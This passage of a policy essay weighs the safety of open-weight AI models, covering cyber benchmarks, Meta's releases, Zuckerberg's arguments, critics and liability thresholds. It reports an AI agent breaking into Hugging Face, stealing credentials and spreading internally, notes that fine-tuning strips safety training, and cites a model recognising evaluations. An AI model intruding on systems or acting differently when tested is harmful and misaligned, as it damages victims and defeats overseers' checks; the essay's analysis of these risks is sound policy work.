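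Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier tools that find flaws automatically, but they think attackers could gain in the short term if leading developers release such models carelessly. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers. This gave defenders better access, as Kapoor and colleagues had assumed, but only because Anthropic kept the model closed. If it had published the weights, attackers would have had the same tool on the same day.

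Some defenders used the head start. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Mozilla shipped a version of Firefox with fixes for 271 bugs that Mythos had found. But finding flaws had become faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced the model, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found.

How long the head start lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on simulated networks. A long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed models. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether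 open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

Some security specialists think they already can, at least in part. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and gpt-oss-120b worked out the one in OpenBSD. Fort's company, AISLE, runs a flaw-finding system that can use models from many developers, so it has an interest in showing that the system matters more than the model. The test also gave each model the relevant piece of code, which skipped the hardest part of the search. Most of the models also reported the FreeBSD flaw in code where it had been fixed. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* instead gave two open-weight models and three closed ones the whole OpenBSD file, and none gave a completely correct answer. A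 good scaffold can make up some of the difference. SANS, a security training organisation, describes research from April 2026 in which a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built scaffold found 10 previously unknown flaws in Chrome.

Kimi K3 was still well short of the leading closed models in July. It did not take full control of the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access.

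The low rating was reasonable for the models of early 2024, which could point out a flaw in a short piece of code. It does not apply to models that can plan and carry out an attack, and K3.1 Pro's results suggest that open-weight models have moved further toward that ability since July.

### A real break-in and its investigation

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent used a malicious data set to run its own code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent reached some internal data sets, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with public models.

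Hugging Face could not tell at first whether the agent ran on a closed or an open-weight model. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the model was its own. The case therefore does not count as misuse of open weights, and it shows that keeping weights private does not by itself prevent an attack. It also shows a problem with the fourth step of the framework, the search for evidence. OpenAI could identify its own model, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with their copies. The lack of documented attacks with open models is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for closed ones.

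The investigation is better evidence for openness. Hugging Face first tried to use leading closed models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Their safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. AISI had noted a lack of effective safeguards in recent open-weight models, and here that lack was an advantage.

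Hugging Face has a business interest in open models, and this is a single case. The company says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted investigators a version with fewer filters, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its attack records, and the credentials in them, to another company during a break-in.

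## What Meta, other developers and their critics say

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cites the Hugging Face investigation as a sign that open models help defenders. He first made his safety case in July 2024 in an essay, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. Much of the essay is about business. Zuckerberg expects open AI models to overtake closed ones, as Linux overtook closed versions of Unix. He writes that companies want to adapt models to their own data without sending it to a supplier, and that they fear depending on a supplier that can change its terms. He also says publishing weights costs Meta little because it doesn't make its money by selling access to models.

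### Zuckerberg's safety argument

In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg divides harm into unintentional and intentional. A model does unintentional harm when, for example, it gives bad health advice to someone who asked in good faith. He expects open models to do less of this harm than closed ones because more people can inspect and test them.

He judges the risk of intentional harm against what a person could quickly find with a search engine, one of the baselines for marginal risk. He accepts that individuals may one day use AI to create entirely new harms, but argues that governments and large companies can use their greater computing power to keep such people in check, as long as everyone has similar generations of models. He gives the example of Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch attackers who use smaller ones. He thinks hostile states would steal closed models anyway,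 so secrecy would mostly hurt small companies and universities.

The argument from computing power works well for spam and fake accounts, where the defender runs the platform and a single missed attempt does little damage. It works less well where defence depends on slow human work. More computing power does not by itself install patches or manufacture vaccines, and software maintainers had already fallen far behind on the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. The point about theft is also flawed, because a stolen model reaches one government, while publishing it also gives it to every small group that could never have stolen it.

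On 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg extended the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent hacking tool, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to secure their systems. He also proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems early. He says defenders will in some cases have more advanced models than attackers.

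Defenders can have better models than attackers only if somebody holds the best ones back for a while, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Zuckerberg differs from Anthropic mainly in wanting defenders to get their head start during training, so that it barely delays public release.

He is less sure about biological and chemical weapons. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, and he would rather control physical materials than knowledge. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. That plan could work for a closed model but not for weights Meta has already published.

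### What Meta publishes and what it keeps

Meta's practice has gone back and forth more than its essays suggest. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025), Zuckerberg promised to share the benefits of superintelligence as broadly as possible, but said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a hint that the company might scale back its open releases.

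In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights. Only selected partners could use it, through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights, on the day of Zuckerberg's August essay. It was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, and its first under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to *Muse Glimmer* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. Glimmer scored 35 on Artificial Analysis' general index, while the closed Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57. Meta promised to open the stronger model within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say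 whether those weights would follow, Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Two releases in October showed that Meta now publishes the weights of some models but withholds those of its most capable ones. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced those most capable models, which the company offered only through its own API and its coding product. Three days later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented a weaker model, and the company published its weights. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion at a time, and it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Running a model of this size therefore no longer takes a data centre, although fine-tuning it takes far more memory.

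In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks the model is most likely Muse Spark 1.2 with more safety training. He places it near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind Kimi K3 in general ability, so it probably adds little danger beyond what existing open models already pose.

Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights are public, and it advises developers to add filters. These measures help people who build products on the model and may stop casual misuse. But OpenAI's test of gpt-oss showed that fine-tuning can undo such training, and Meta did not say in its announcement whether it had run a similar test. It did say that the model met the release thresholds of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, in chemical and biological weapons, and in loss of control over AI. Meta had not yet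 published the full evaluation report when it released the weights.

Meta's earlier safety report on the original Muse Spark includes a finding by Apollo Research that the model recognised it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This makes such tests harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) contrasts this with Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. The August essay likewise says that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading companies train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta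 can answer that it is not keeping Muse Wonder to itself because it sells access to it. But if paid access is enough to preserve the balance of power, Zuckerberg's main safety argument supports wide access, which closed models can also provide.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, criticized the essay, pointing to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked how anyone expects to control something far more capable, and called on governments to bring about a pause. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that people need open models to protect systems such as voting and benefits from AI hackers, but objected to everyone depending on Meta's models, even open ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

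### Other arguments for openness

Many open-source developers do not share Meta's interests, and some of their arguments are stronger than Zuckerberg's. In October 2023, as governments gathered in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, Mozilla published a joint statement on safety and openness. The signers included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher; and Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called it naive at best to think that only tight proprietary control can protect society, and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

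The statement gives no evidence on particular threats, and it does not address the fact that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are released. Its signers were mostly responding to the idea that closed development is safe by default, and the closed model that broke into Hugging Face is a good counterexample to that idea.

LeCun cares most about who will control information. He expects people to get much of their knowledge through AI assistants. He argues that a few companies should not decide what those assistants tell the world, and that people with different languages and values need models they can change themselves. None of the substitutes that Seger and colleagues propose would give them such models. LeCun has also long argued that current language models are too limited to threaten humanity, but that doesn't settle whether they can help a human attacker.

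Ng would regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He compares a model to an electric motor, which someone can put into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and says it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb. The comparison works for a company that sells a medical chatbot, because regulators can inspect the product, but less well for a person who runs a model at home, because nobody sees that application until it has caused harm.

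EleutherAI, which began as a group of volunteers reproducing large language models in the open, defends open models on research grounds. Explaining its releases in 2021, it argued that safety researchers need direct access to large models and that rich organisations would build them anyway. Its later Pythia project published 16 models, their training data and 154 saved stages of each model's training, so that anyone could study how a model learns a skill or a fact. An ordinary API doesn't provide this access. EleutherAI researchers also led the *Deep Ignorance* work on data filtering. These are good reasons to have open models, but they apply mostly to small and medium ones and less to the most capable model of the year.

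### Who answers for a modified model

To keep people from turning published models into weapons, a law can put duties on the original developer, on the person who modifies the model, or on both. California's legislature tried to divide these duties in SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Its final version applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers had to write a safety plan, test for "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons, and take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms.

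Early drafts of the bill set no limit on how much someone could change a model before the original developer stopped being responsible for it. After protests, legislators added one. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become the developer of a new model and take on the duties for it. A model fine-tuned below that threshold would still count as a derivative of the original.

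Open-source developers still objected. Meta argued that no company can foresee or control what others do with its weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill would punish original developers for other people's misuse and make them reluctant to share their work. Supporters answered that it required reasonable care, not a guarantee. But reasonable care is hard to define for a model whose refusals anyone can remove. If no safeguard survives fine-tuning and the model could do enough damage, a developer may be able to meet that standard only by not publishing the model, an outcome Meta feared and some safety researchers wanted.

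Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based only on their size and cost, so it could miss smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The European Union uses a relative threshold to decide when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider with their own legal duties. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For most models, those duties cover only the modification. If the original poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the modifier also has to assess and reduce that risk.

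Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the training cost about $420 million. A company then fine-tunes the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for about $70 million. Under SB 1047, the company would have passed both limits and become the developer of a new model. It does not become a provider under the EU guideline, because it used 17% of the original computation and the threshold is a third.

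An attacker with $1 million, about the budget OpenAI assumed in its malicious fine-tuning test, could buy roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. That is 0.24% of the compute used in the original training, far below both thresholds. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible for having taken reasonable care. In the EU, the original provider still has to assess systemic risk, and the attacker has no duties as a provider. Criminal law would apply to the attacker in both California and the EU, but only after a crime had been committed.

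Both thresholds are therefore more useful for sorting out companies' paperwork than for finding dangerous modifications. The survey by Davidson and colleagues showed that even very effective fine-tuning usually stays far below them. A threshold low enough to catch such cases would also catch thousands of harmless projects, so whoever first publishes the weights has to bear most of the duty to consider malicious fine-tuning.

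EU law exempts open-source developers from certain documentation requirements, but Kitson notes that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. Muse Spark Open may be ruled out both by systemic risk and by its licence. Lambert reports that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate licence from Meta, and the Commission's guidelines do not accept licences with such restrictions as open source. Muse Glimmer, which is released under Apache 2.0, is much more likely to qualify.

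### The letter and the reply of July 2026

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned these questions into a dispute about Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, and OpenAI signed it after publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he did not want a ban either. He asked for mandatory testing of both open and closed models, and he doubted that wide access to powerful models favours defenders.

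Neither side wanted to outlaw open weights, so they were closer than the tone of the dispute suggested. They disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof. The letter's word "premature" implies that critics must first show the danger, whereas Amodei would require developers to show that a model is safe enough before releasing its weights. His doubt about defenders matches Anthropic researchers' short-term worry about Mythos Preview.

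A common test would still be harder for open developers to meet, because they have to allow in advance for later fine-tuning and better scaffolds. The extra burden reflects the risk, so it is not obviously unfair, but applying the same rules to everyone could in practice keep some models closed. A US requirement also would not stop a company in China from publishing weights abroad.

Zuckerberg answered part of this in August. He opposes restricting foreign open models because that would leave Americans with worse AI and fewer suppliers. He wants the United States to compete by publishing better open models. He prefers close cooperation with the government to what Meta calls "a rigid process and review timeline", because the country could lose its lead if it were delayed by even a month.

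US policy before the letter had mostly favoured openness. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights and advised the government to monitor the risks. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. The measures reported since Kimi K3 are aimed at Chinese companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on those that use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's output. In October TechCentral.ie reported that US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek. Neither step bans publishing weights or requires the kind of testing Amodei asked for, and Meta released Muse Spark Open in October.

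### Commercial interests

Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from access to closed models, and a free model that is almost as good takes customers from them. In 2023, LeCun accused leading companies of spreading fear so that regulation would shut out open competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica. OpenAI has an interest in both closed and open models, since it also publishes the open-weight gpt-oss.

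The companies that signed the July letter have as much at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, regardless of who made it. Microsoft rents out computers to run models and offers the weights of Muse Spark Open on its platform. In 2024 Meta could say that selling access to models was not its business, but it now charges for Muse Wonder, and its new licence lets it negotiate with large companies that build on Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", but Lambert points out that the Muse licence also puts conditions on the model's output, so developers cannot be sure they may use that output to train other models.

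Commercial interests don't make these arguments wrong, and researchers with little to sell also disagree, with EleutherAI on one side and Seger and colleagues on the other. But a company's claim about the safety of its own model, or the danger of a competitor's, needs outside testing before anyone relies on it.

| Party | Would allow | Would test | Would restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Open weights below its best models; foreign open models | Its own models, against criteria its board approves; early versions go to the government | Weights of its most advanced models, in general |
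| Signers of the 2023 statement | Broad access to models | Independent research and public scrutiny | No particular models |
| Ng | The technology itself | Products built on it | Harmful applications |
| Signers of the July 2026 letter | Open models | No common test | Nothing "prematurely" |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Open and closed models, with no ban on open weights | Both, by law | Depends on the test results |
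| Seger and colleagues | Most open releases | Risks before release, including fine-tuning | Weights of some highly capable models, at least at first |
| European Union | Open models, with less paperwork below systemic risk | Models with systemic risk, whatever the licence | Providers that break the rules, with fines of up to 3% of turnover |
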